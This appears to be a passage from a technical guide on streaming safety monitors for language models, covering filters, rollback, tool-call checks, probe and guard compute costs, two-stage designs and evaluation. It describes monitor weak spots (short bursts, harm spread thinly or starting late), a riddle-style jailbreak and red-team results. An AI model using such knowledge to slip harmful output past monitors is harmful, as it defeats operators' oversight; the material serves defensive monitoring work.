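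The Asynchronous Filter sends every token immediately. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, which is roughly 250 English tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens per second. In Microsoft's example, the model starts outputting the lyrics of "Hey Jude" at a user's request. The copyright filter stops the stream with a signal covering characters 65 to 1,056, so the user could have received nearly a thousand characters by then.

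Microsoft (2023) first limited this mode to approved customers, but now any customer can turn it on. Microsoft recommends that customers remove flagged text from the screen themselves. The stream includes a number, "check_offset", that shows how far the filter has checked. An application could use this to hide or grey out unchecked text, in effect building its own buffer.

A product that advertises streaming support may still check only the complete response. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* describes a check that "fully supports streaming responses" by collecting all the chunks and moderating the assembled text. Portkey, whose software also sits between an application and its model, calls its output checks on streams "informational only", so the application has to act on the result. A buyer can test a product by streaming a response with a forbidden phrase in the middle and watching what appears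 on the screen.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest action is to stop the response, which also saves computation. In SentGuard's tests, stopping at the first alarm saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the benchmark. But a response that breaks off without explanation looks like a fault, and the harmful part may still be on the screen.

The application has to deal with any harmful text it has already displayed. NeMo Guardrails ends the stream with an error message in JSON. One of NVIDIA's sample programs prints each piece of text as it arrives, and a comment in the code reminds the developer to add a check for this error. Without that check, the harmful text may stay on the screen, followed by the raw JSON.

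Replacing text works well while it is still in the buffer, because the service can delete the hidden tokens and show a short refusal before the user sees the original. Replacing visible text is less effective, since the user may already have read or copied it. *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends removing the passage and telling the user that it was removed. An unexplained disappearance would be more confusing, particularly after a false alarm.

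A third option is to regenerate the text from an earlier point. *CARE* (2025) describes a basic version in which the service clears the buffer after an alarm and the model writes a new continuation from the last token shown. The service repeats this up to a set number of times. *CARE* describes the method as simple but of limited effectiveness.

Regenerating flagged text can fail because the new attempt starts from the same text with the same settings. If 90% of continuations are harmful, five new attempts will all be harmful 59% of the time. Repeated attempts also give harmful text more chances to get past the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of harmful continuations and never flags a harmless one. If the service stops at the first alarm, users see harmful text in 9% of cases. If it allows five retries and misses occur independently, they see it in about 34%. Regeneration therefore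 suits cases where most continuations would be harmless, and a service that uses it should allow very few retries.

If the software deletes more text than the buffer holds, the user will already have seen some of the deleted text. Any harmful tokens it leaves in place influence what the model writes next. The software must also return everything that depends on the deleted text to its earlier state. Ettifouri and colleagues, who regenerate mathematical solutions after a CUSUM alarm, restore the tokens, the model's stored intermediate results and the detector's state together. If the detector kept its old total, it could raise another alarm on the first new token.

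The service can also ask a person to check the text, but this takes minutes rather than fractions of a second. That delay is acceptable before a large payment but not in the middle of a chat, so a person can review most chat alarms only afterwards, unless a second classifier first reduces them to a few that are worth waiting for.

### Tool calls

Besides writing to a user, some models can produce a tool call, which is text that instructs other software to do something, such as send an email or delete a file. A service must finish checking a tool call before running it, because it cannot recall a sent email the way it can remove a paragraph from the screen. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record and check what agents do, calls such checks critical for high-impact tools.

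Holding back a call adds only the time the check takes. The software can't run the call until it is complete, so users have no reason to see part of it early.

A per-token monitor is poorly suited to checking tool calls. A call to delete a customer's account might be only a dozen tokens long, too short for the windows discussed earlier, and its wording is the same whether or not the customer asked for it. The checker therefore needs the user's request. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), it receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full details of the proposed call and notes on its effects. An error, a timeout or an invalid reply from the checker counts as a block, which engineers call failing closed. A chat service that shows text immediately does the opposite and keeps showing text when its guard crashes.

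The check should run in the software that executes the model's tool calls. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook, a point where the software pauses until it receives a decision. Planted instructions may cause the model to request a harmful action, but they do not let the request bypass the hook. Claude Code, Cursor and LangChain, which developers use to run or build agents, already offer such hooks.

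Some of the checks need no model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses fixed rules that run in microseconds to milliseconds, such as confirming that a file exists or that a call has the right format. A false alarm wastes one step, which the agent can retry. These rules catch malformed actions, but not well-formed actions that the user didn't want.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate a computer's screen. The system requires confirmation before a final click on a button such as "Pay now". It also checks actions that appear reversible, because there may be no working way to undo them. If it is unclear whether an action needs a check, the system runs one, since an unnecessary check takes only one extra call to the checker.

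The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can pass a call, block it or send the agent feedback so it can correct the call. If the agent runs out of retries, the software blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the earlier feedback.

Operators need to confirm that their existing filters cover tool calls. On Microsoft's agent platform, checks on tool calls and on the results that tools return are still in preview, and an agent's own settings completely replace those of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent is set to check for violent content only in the user's messages and the final answer, so its tool calls are not checked for violence.

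## Compute cost and two-stage checking

A monitor can use a lot of compute even when it adds no noticeable delay. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, parallel checks delayed the end of a response by only 36 milliseconds, but the guard was busy for 576 milliseconds of the 3.2 seconds that a model writing 50 tokens per second would need to produce the response. A guard that handles one check at a time could therefore keep up with only five or six conversations at once.

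Latency is the time one user waits, and throughput is the amount of text a machine can process per second. A monitor that runs on the same accelerator (the chip, usually a GPU, that does the computation) as the model reduces throughput because it takes time and memory from other users' requests. Moving the monitor to a second accelerator avoids this, but the operator must pay for that accelerator.

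### Operations per token

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter, so a guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token, or 21,000 times as many. The exact size of the monitored model hardly matters, because even doubling both the number of layers and their width would raise the probe's total only to 1.5 million, less than a five-thousandth of the guard's.

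If the model being monitored has 27 billion parameters, it needs about 54 billion operations per token. The guard adds 15% to that, and the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1%. Shu, Li and Xue (2026) write in *Stop Early, Spend Less* that a separate moderation model doubles the cost of running a service, but that is true only if the guard is about as large as the model it monitors.

These estimates leave out attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so guards need more compute on long conversations than estimated.

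### Why extra operations may take no extra time

An accelerator must read all the model's weights from memory to generate a token. When it is generating only one response, it spends most of its time on this reading and does little arithmetic. Servers therefore batch responses, generating tokens for many at once so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. With a large enough batch, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and the monitor's operations start to slow down every response in the batch.

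Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, measured three monitors on one GPU while it processed a single response with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters:

- Qwen3Guard-Stream, in the version that is the same size as the model.
- SingProbe, a probe from the Chinese company Ant Group that reads three of the model's layers.
- ToRA, their own design, which adds a second path through the upper half of the model. This path uses the same weights with small trained adjustments and ends in a classifier. The software reads each shared weight once for both paths.

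The table shows the results. The last column uses the 813 harmful responses described earlier, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of a separate set of safe responses. (A MiB is about a megabyte.)

| Monitor | Tokens per second | Added time per token | Extra memory for an 8,000-token text | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 336 | – | – | – |
| SingProbe | 331 | 1.2–1.7% | 6 MiB | 71.8% |
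| ToRA | 325 | 2.8–4.0% | 9 MiB | 83.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 181 | 84–89% | 2,049 MiB | 84.7% |

ToRA caught nearly as many harmful responses as the guard, with nearly as little compute as the probe. The comparison is a little unfair to SingProbe, which flagged 4.8% of new safe responses while the other two flagged more than 8%. Some of its lower recall therefore reflects an effectively stricter threshold. ToRA was also trained on Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels for where harm begins, which may have helped it on a test set that the Qwen Team built.

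The more important caveat is that ToRA may reduce throughput on a busy server. Its second path adds about 41% to the number of operations but only 3% or 4% to the time, because it uses arithmetic capacity that sits idle when the GPU serves one person. A busy server has much less idle capacity, so the overhead there could be closer to 41%. Zibakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may shrink with larger batches. ToRA therefore looks promising for an assistant on someone's own computer but is unproven for a large chat service.

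The guard's overhead of 84–89% comes from pairing it with a model of its own size. The guard takes about 2.5 milliseconds per token, so it would add about 13% to the generation time of a larger model that produces 50 tokens per second, even if generation paused for each check.

Memory may limit a guard more than time does. The guard uses 2,049 MiB, of which 1,139 hold its weights, which all users share. The other 910 hold results for one conversation, and every further conversation of that length needs another 910. A hundred such conversations would take about 95 gigabytes, which the server could otherwise use to handle more users. ToRA avoids this by reusing results the main model has already stored.

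Other measurements also suggest that probes need little compute. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team, puts the serving overhead below 0.5%. This is lower than Zibakhsh and colleagues' figure for the same kind of probe, probably because the Sing Team used a larger model, which takes longer to generate each token. Shu and colleagues claim that their probes take less than a millisecond per token, which is easy to believe, since SingProbe took about 0.05 milliseconds in the GPU test.

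A detector that reads activations can still be slow. *TrajGuard* (2026), which follows how a model's activations change as it writes, reports 5.2 milliseconds per token. At 50 tokens per second, that is about a quarter of the time available for each token.

### Storing earlier results

A guard that starts from scratch at every check processes the same text many times. If it checks a 2,048-token response after every 32 tokens, it makes 64 checks and processes 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 66,560 tokens, about 33 times the length of the response. Checking after every token would raise the total to about 2.1 million. A guard that caches (stores) its intermediate results processes each token once, for a total of 2,048.

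The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two of these approaches. Qwen's guard for complete responses reread the text every 32 tokens, while its streaming guard processed each new token once. The streaming guard's processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, while the other guard's grew much faster. The times are relative, so they can't be used to estimate how many users a server could support.

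The comparison also overstates how much compute the older kind of guard needs, because a server can cache the unchanged beginning of a text for that guard too. The guard would then process only the new chunk and any instructions that follow it, and write a verdict. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this kind of caching for a guard that reads the response in batches of tokens.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a separate guard took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token response, while the paper's own method took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the response's length. That method inserts the few tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply and applies a probe to the model's activations there. The guard's time is for reading the whole response at once, and it would be much shorter if the guard had cached the earlier text. Each check with the paper's method takes about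 as long as generating one token, so running it at every token would roughly double the generation time, while running it every 100 tokens would add only about 1%.

### Checking less often

A guard model that reads 32 tokens in one pass does about as many operations as one that reads them separately, but it reads its own weights once instead of 32 times. At two bytes per parameter, a guard with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes. Checking a single response at every token, at 50 tokens per second, requires reading 400 gigabytes of weights per second. Checking in chunks of 32 tokens reduces this to 12.5 gigabytes per second, but the guard has to wait for each chunk to fill.

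A monitor can also skip tokens. The method in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) checks a random 20% of the steps. At each of those steps, a version of the model with extra safety training evaluates the text so far.

Skipping tokens loses less evidence when neighbouring scores are correlated, because they largely repeat each other. A monitor that scored every fifth token would keep only a fifth of the information if the scores were independent, but about 56% with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier. In the correlated case, the shortest possible detection delay would nearly double, while the number of checks would fall by 80%. This is worthwhile for a check that needs a lot of compute but pointless for a probe, which needs almost none even when run at every token.

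### The arithmetic of two stages

The biggest savings come from using the expensive checker only when a cheap one is suspicious. If the first stage costs c₁ per token, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of the traffic (passes it to the second stage), the average cost is

C = c₁ + e × c₂.

If a probe escalates 5% of traffic to a guard with 4 billion parameters, the two stages together use an average of 377,000 + 0.05 × 8 billion, or about 400 million, operations per token. This is a twentieth of the computation needed to run the guard on everything. Nearly all of it comes from the guard, so halving the escalated share would roughly halve the total.

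A company that can't read the model's activations might use a small guard as its first stage. If that guard has 1 billion parameters and escalates the same 5%, the total is 2 billion + 0.4 billion, or 2.4 billion operations, which is 70% fewer than using the large guard alone. Escalating less would hardly reduce the total, because the small guard alone needs a quarter as many operations as the large one.

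In the formula, e is the share of tokens escalated, not the share of conversations. If escalated conversations are three times as long as the average, escalating 5% of all conversations sends 15% of tokens to the second stage. The second checker must also read the conversation from the beginning when it is first called, so any hold-back buffer must allow for that time.

The first stage can tolerate many more false alarms than a monitor that cuts responses off, because each one only triggers a second check. In the artificial example, raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 5% per response would shorten CUSUM's average delay from 26 tokens to about 18.

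Misses in the first stage are more serious, because the second stage checks only what the first escalates. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful responses and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A builder should therefore choose the first threshold for high recall, setting it as low as the budget for second checks allows, and use the second threshold to control false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this in their first two-stage system. They set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal data, and the second to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone.

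### Anthropic's four designs

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for detecting requests for help with weapons. The table shows how much compute each uses relative to the first, and the share of real users' queries each would refuse.

| Design | What checks the conversation | Relative cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier for the prompt and another for the response | 100 | 0.073% |
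| Exchange classifier | One classifier that reads the prompt and response together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | A small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | A probe, then the probe and a language model combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The formula explains most of the reduction in compute. In the third design, the small model uses a third as much compute as the larger model and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. The larger model is based on Claude Haiku 4.5. If running the larger model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

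However, only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8 comes from having two stages. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone. The two-stage arrangement accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives from their rounded figures.

The fourth design replaces the small model with a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055. The new total is about an eighth of the old one, in line with the drop from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

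For an escalated conversation, the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Suppose the probe gives a logit of +3 and the classifier gives −4. The final score is −0.15, or 46%, so the classifier's score has largely offset the probe's. Keeping the probe's score in the final decision makes sense because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. In an earlier experiment, an equally weighted combination was close to the best possible. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data, so the gain it showed may be slightly too large.

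The refusal rate in the last row comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the results. This one ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. At these rates, a million queries would lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. The second stage would refuse about one in 110 of the cases it received and clear the rest. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many of those 500 queries were harmful.

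Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for Anthropic's original system, a reduction of 87%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the last-generation design refused 0.073%, and the reduction from that rate is only about a third. The probe-first system also refused slightly more queries than the two designs before it, although the designs guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask different things. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it reduces compute, which it did without making the system easier to attack in human tests.

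The relative figure of 3.5 means that the new system uses 3.5% of the earlier monitor's computation, not 3.5% of the computation needed to run Claude. Sharma and colleagues' original system added 23% to the computation. If the last-generation design here added about the same, the new system would add around 0.8%, but that is only a rough guess.

The hundredfold saving also mentioned in the paper comes from a fixed set of weapons-related conversations, on which the probe and Haiku classifier together did better than the classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. A saving that large requires escalating only about 1% of the traffic. At the 5.5% escalated in the shadow deployment, the saving over running Haiku on everything is about eighteenfold.

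### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for their probe, which detects cyberattack requests. Prompts that score below the lower threshold count as harmless, and those above the upper one count as attacks. Only the prompts in between go to a general-purpose Gemini model instructed to spot attacks.

This differs from Anthropic's design, which checks every high-scoring prompt a second time. Letting the probe alone classify the highest-scoring prompts saves little computation when attacks are rare, because few prompts score that high. It also leaves the probe's mistakes on those prompts uncorrected, so Anthropic's design seems better for a service that blocks users.

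The team's weighted error rate, described earlier, was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 2.64% for the selected probe alone. Combining the two gave a lower error rate than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the safest conclusion is that the combination is about as accurate as Flash.

Kramár and colleagues also report that the best results came from sending about 8% of prompts to the language model. If every prompt took the same compute, that would reduce compute by a factor of about 12, not 50. The figures may refer to different settings, or the escalated prompts may have been shorter than average. Some test prompts were around a million tokens long, so sending even a few to Flash would change the total compute a lot.

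Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. The two detectors have different weaknesses. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 7% for the probe. But the probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, while Flash missed 14%. Using the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second model didn't help either. It had a slightly higher error than Flash when used alone, and combinations with Flash were better than those with Pro at every level of cost.

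### Which companies use such monitors

Cunningham and colleagues say the probe-first system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. At Google, Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. Their experiments covered only prompts, so they are not evidence that Google checks Gemini's responses token by token.

OpenAI has also described a two-stage system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage is a fast classifier that decides whether a text is about biology, and only texts that are go to a second check that uses more compute. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, but this design also sends harmless biology texts, such as students' homework, to the second stage. It could also miss a request that hides its subject. In one attack that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the user asks for instructions for making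 hydrochloric acid in the form of a riddle about "winter's breath".

The *SingProbe Technical Report* lists Alibaba's Kelp, also called PlugGuard, as another industrial system that reads a model's activations. The published details cover particular versions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show what protects the companies' newest models.

Smaller operators can now get much of this without building it. Ant Group has released versions of SingProbe for 29 open models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, along with code for vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. An operator of one of these models could use SingProbe as the first stage and an existing guard as the second, but would still have to set both thresholds using its own traffic.

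## Testing a monitor and finding what it misses

A ready-made probe or guard comes with test results from someone else's data. The operator still has to find out how the complete monitor, including its window and threshold, performs on the service's own responses. The test has six steps:

1. Replay stored responses through the monitor token by token.
2. Measure recall and delay at a fixed false-alarm rate per response.
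3. Include the misses in the average delay.
4. Break the results down by length, language, topic and position of the harm.
5. Run the monitor silently on live traffic.
6. Recalibrate when the model, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) or the traffic changes.

### Replaying stored responses

In a replay, the monitor receives a stored response one token at a time, and the tester records every score and the position of the first alarm. All settings must match those of the live service, as in calibration. A probe or streaming guard can process the whole response in one pass, because later tokens can't change its earlier scores. If a classifier reads text in both directions, the tester must rerun it on every prefix.

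Detectors that split text differently need to be compared at the same points in the text. Guan and colleagues scored the text after every 32 characters. Kavumba and colleagues converted the tokens of one model family back into text and gave every guard the same prefixes. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they should all go into the same set, either calibration or test.

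The labels also need checking. Guan and colleagues had a language model judge which responses were harmful, and one of the researchers read 624 responses to check its labels. With an older set of grading instructions, the model labeled 11.2% of safe responses harmful and 8.2% of harmful ones safe. Better instructions cut these error rates to 2.3% and 0.8%.

Mislabeling even 0.8% of harmful responses as safe is a lot when the monitor being tested is allowed to flag only 0.1% of harmless responses. In a test set with 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful responses, this judge would label about 40 harmful ones safe. A monitor that made no mistakes would flag all 40, and the tester would record a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. Someone should therefore read every apparent false alarm before counting it.

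### Recall and delay at the same false-alarm rate

The tester sets the threshold on the calibration set to reach a target false-alarm rate, then measures the actual rate on the test set, which can be far from the target. When Guan and colleagues aimed for 1% on complete responses, the actual rates of their six monitors ranged from 0.2% to 6.8%. When they aimed for 5%, the rates ranged from 5.6% to 19.0%. They set these thresholds using only 51 safe responses.

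Such gaps can make the wrong monitor look better. At the 5% setting, the probe that averages the whole text caught 98.6% of harmful responses and flagged 19.0% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 96.8% and flagged only 5.6%. To compare detectors fairly, the tester can adjust their thresholds until all of them flag the same share of harmless test responses. The tester still needs the original thresholds to predict how the live service will behave.

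A strict false-alarm target also needs a large test set. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent harmless responses, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.1%. With 300 responses, the same result would only rule out rates above 1%. To estimate the uncertainty in recall or delay, the tester should resample whole responses, as Itkin does, because tokens from the same response aren't independent.

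An average delay that leaves out misses favors monitors that catch only the easy cases. Suppose every harmful stretch is 100 tokens long. One monitor catches half of the stretches after 10 tokens on average, and another catches 90% of them after 30. The first looks three times as fast, but if each miss counts as 100 tokens, the averages are 55 for the first monitor and 37 for the second. Itkin counts each miss as all the tokens left in the answer. Where harmful stretches are short, the length of the stretch is a better penalty because it is the amount of harmful text the user saw.

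### Why equal AUCs can hide large differences

Papers often report the AUC over all tokens, which doesn't depend on where in a response the errors fall.

A hypothetical test contains 1,000 harmless responses of 500 tokens each and 100 responses of 100 tokens each that are harmful throughout. Two detectors mark each token as suspicious or not, and the alarm goes off at the first token marked suspicious.

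| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tokens marked | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful tokens marked | 60% | 60% |
| Token-level AUC | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Harmless responses with a false alarm | 2% | 50% |
| Harmful tokens until the alarm | 1 | 41 |

Each detector wrongly marks 5,000 harmless tokens. Detector A's errors are in 20 responses, 250 in each, while Detector B's are in 500 responses, 10 in each. Detector A marks the first 60 tokens of every harmful response, and Detector B marks the last 60. Averaging over a window might remove many of Detector B's scattered false alarms, but it couldn't make Detector B raise the alarm earlier.

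Guan and colleagues found a similar contrast between two real monitors, although they measured AUC on complete responses rather than tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream had an AUC of 0.996, and a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned as a safety classifier had 0.995. On streamed output, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 94.8% of harmful responses and flagged 5.8% of safe ones. The fine-tuned model, which they had trained on complete responses, caught 57.5% of harmful responses and flagged 16.3% of safe ones.

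AUC is also insensitive to performance at low false-alarm rates. A training method developed by He and colleagues raised one AUC only from 97.4% to about 98.2%, but it raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by 36% in relative terms.

### What "caught" should mean

Most test sets label whole responses, so the simplest rule counts a harmful response as caught if the alarm goes off anywhere in it. Guan and colleagues' streaming recall uses this rule. The rule gives credit for alarms that go off by chance before the harm begins and for alarms that come after the user has read the harmful part.

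A better test needs someone to mark where the harm starts and ends, at least in a few hundred harmful responses. The tester can then sort the responses into four groups:

- On time: the alarm comes after the harm starts but soon enough to keep the harmful text from the user. With a hold-back buffer, this means before any harmful token leaves the buffer.
- Late: the user has already seen some of the harmful text. The tester should record how much.
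- Early: the alarm comes before the harm starts.
- Missed: the alarm never goes off.

Alarms that come before any harmful text are the hardest to judge. They are false alarms if the monitor is supposed to react only to harmful text, but a forecaster such as StreamGuard may have correctly predicted the harm. One way to check is to compare the alarm rate with the rate on harmless responses to similar prompts. Suppose 10% of responses whose harm starts after token 200 set off an alarm in the first 200 tokens, compared with 1% of the harmless responses. Chance would then explain only about a tenth of the early alarms.

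Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. They chose the end because such sentences often open with neutral words, so the exact token where harm begins is unclear. Their rule distinguishes late alarms from misses, but not early alarms from prompt ones. One experimental version of StreamGuard, trained on the least harmful of its sampled continuations, caught about 91% of harmful responses in total but only 82.5% on time.

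Cunningham and colleagues graded the whole answer for harmful detail, regardless of when the alarm came. In tests with weapons questions, it may be better to grade only the text released before the alarm, because that would show whether the user already had a useful answer.

### Breaking the results down

Kramár and colleagues offer a good example of this step. They report separate false-alarm rates for four kinds of harmless prompts and separate miss rates for five kinds of attacks. They also kept whole categories, including very long prompts and known jailbreaks, out of both training and threshold-setting, so the results on those categories show how well the probe works on unfamiliar text.

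Tests of response monitors probably neglect harm that starts late more than any other category. The 813-response test used to evaluate several guards hardly covers it. A tester can check for it by placing the same harmful passage near the beginning, middle and end of otherwise harmless responses. The joins may be unnatural, so the tester should also insert harmless passages to check that the joins alone don't set off the alarm.

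Language can affect a window's coverage and the false alarm rate as well as the detector's accuracy. If a tokenizer uses twice as many tokens for a Thai sentence as for its English translation, a 64-token window covers half as much meaning in Thai, and the same response in Thai has about twice as many chances to cause a false alarm.

Splitting the test results into groups soon leaves few examples in each. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 harmful responses in one group, its true recall for that group could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A surprising result in a small group is a reason to collect more examples before changing the monitor.

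### Finding the cause

The overall figures show how often the monitor fails. To find out why, the tester has to look at the per-token scores in the responses the monitor got wrong. Five causes are common, and each leaves a different pattern in those scores.

When a harmful stretch is shorter than the window, recall drops steeply as the stretch gets shorter, because the window's average stays below the threshold even though the harmful tokens score high. A second rule on the latest score or a list of forbidden strings can help, as described earlier for short bursts.

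Harm spread thinly across a long response produces many small rises in the combined value and no large one. Another sign of it is that a guard reading the complete response flags it when the streaming monitor raised no alarm. Counting suspicious tokens over the whole response helps only if the scores are good. In the artificial example, 100 harmful tokens scattered in groups of four through a 2,000-token response would raise the sum of all the scores by 100, but chance gives that sum a standard deviation of about 45. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor based on the sum would catch only about 20% of such responses. Having a guard check the whole text at the end works better, though it comes too late to hide what the user has already seen.

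Harmless technical text causes false alarms. They cluster in a few subjects, and the technical terms themselves get the highest scores. According to He and colleagues, an earlier probe still had this problem after training on a substantial amount of harmless technical text. They addressed it by making their own probe use evidence from several windows. Larger guards may also rely less on vocabulary. In Kavumba and colleagues' tests on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, a version of StreamGuard with 0.3 billion parameters flagged 11.6%, and one from the same model family with 1 billion flagged 5.2%. If neither remedy is enough, the alarm can trigger a second check.

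Some responses are harmful only in the context of the prompt. "Yes, that should be enough for someone of her weight" could be about travel-sickness tablets or poison. The tester can detect such cases by having people label a sample of responses twice, first without the prompt and then with it. If many labels change from harmless to harmful, the monitor needs to read the prompt too, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. A monitor that reads the prompt may learn to react to it alone, so the test set should include refusals and safe answers to alarming questions.

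The last cause is a difference between the training data and the text the service produces. Recall stays high on test responses from the same source as the training data but falls on new sources, such as another model or longer conversations. Training on more varied text helps. A second check by a language model also helps because, according to Kramár and colleagues, language models handle unfamiliar text better than probes do.

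A monitor's score can change just because the definition of harm has changed. In Kavumba and colleagues' comparison, counting controversial content as safe instead of unsafe raised the F1 of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream from 73.0 to 81.7 on ToxicChat but lowered it from 85.9 to 75.5 on Aegis. Both datasets are collections of user prompts. Before retraining a detector, the operator should check whether the test labels follow the service's own policy.

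### Tests by people trying to break the monitor

Stored responses can't show what happens when someone keeps trying to get past the monitor. Companies test this by paying red-teamers to attack the system. Cunningham and colleagues' January 2026 paper gives results for all four of Anthropic's designs. The red-teamers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

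| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe first (production) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The team estimates that the attacks on the production system took 1,736 hours in total. The one successful method took 30 hours to find. It did not work on all eight questions, unlike four of the methods that beat the last-generation design.

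These results are encouraging, but the counts are too small to show how much better the production system is. If it were exactly as easy to break as the last-generation design, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur about 15% of the time. That figure assumes queries are independent, but one person may send hundreds while refining the same idea. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

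The results also depend on who attacks the monitor. No participant in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the two classifiers run in stages, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

People who can keep testing a monitor will adapt to it, so good results on a fixed set of attacks overstate the protection it gives. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite research arguing that such a reduction is extremely hard and perhaps impossible to achieve.

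### Live traffic and recalibration

Running the monitor silently on live traffic, as Anthropic did in a month-long shadow deployment, shows how often it would interrupt real users. It doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows which unflagged responses were harmful. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer reading a random sample would have to read about 10,000 to find one. Reviewers will find more misses by reading the responses that scored just below the threshold and those that a slower guard flagged but the monitor didn't.

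After release, the operator needs to know when the threshold has stopped working, and a change in the number of alarms per day is a simple warning sign. Suppose a service produces 10,000 responses a day and the monitor normally flags 0.1% of them, or about ten. If alarms are independent, more than 20 in a day would happen by chance only about once in 600 days. A sudden drop also deserves attention, because a probe may stop detecting harm after a model update.

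An update can also change how much harmful output a monitor has to catch. Guan and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. The average success rate of two jailbreaks rose from 5.8% to 50.0%. When they used a probe to flag responses and replaced those with refusals, the rate fell to 4.2%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe read the activations of a separate model that the update hadn't changed, so a probe attached to the updated model might have done worse.

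The monitor might also have kept working after the update. He and colleagues found that probes trained on one version of a model could still separate harmful from harmless text, with an AUC of about 98.9%, after fine-tuning had changed how the model wrote. But a high AUC doesn't mean the old threshold is still right. If an update adds 1 to every score, the AUC stays the same but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold goes up.

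A new tokenizer changes how much text each setting measured in tokens covers. If each new token holds 25% more text on average, a 64-token window covers as much text as 80 tokens did before. The operator has to retrain any probe, choose the window and buffer again, and use harmless responses from the new model to set a new threshold.

Recall is harder to remeasure when the model changes, because the stored harmful responses came from the old model and the new one may refuse the same requests. Replaying the old responses through the new model gives a rough check. The operator should add harmful responses from the new model to the stored set as they turn up, and keep some of them out of training for the next test.
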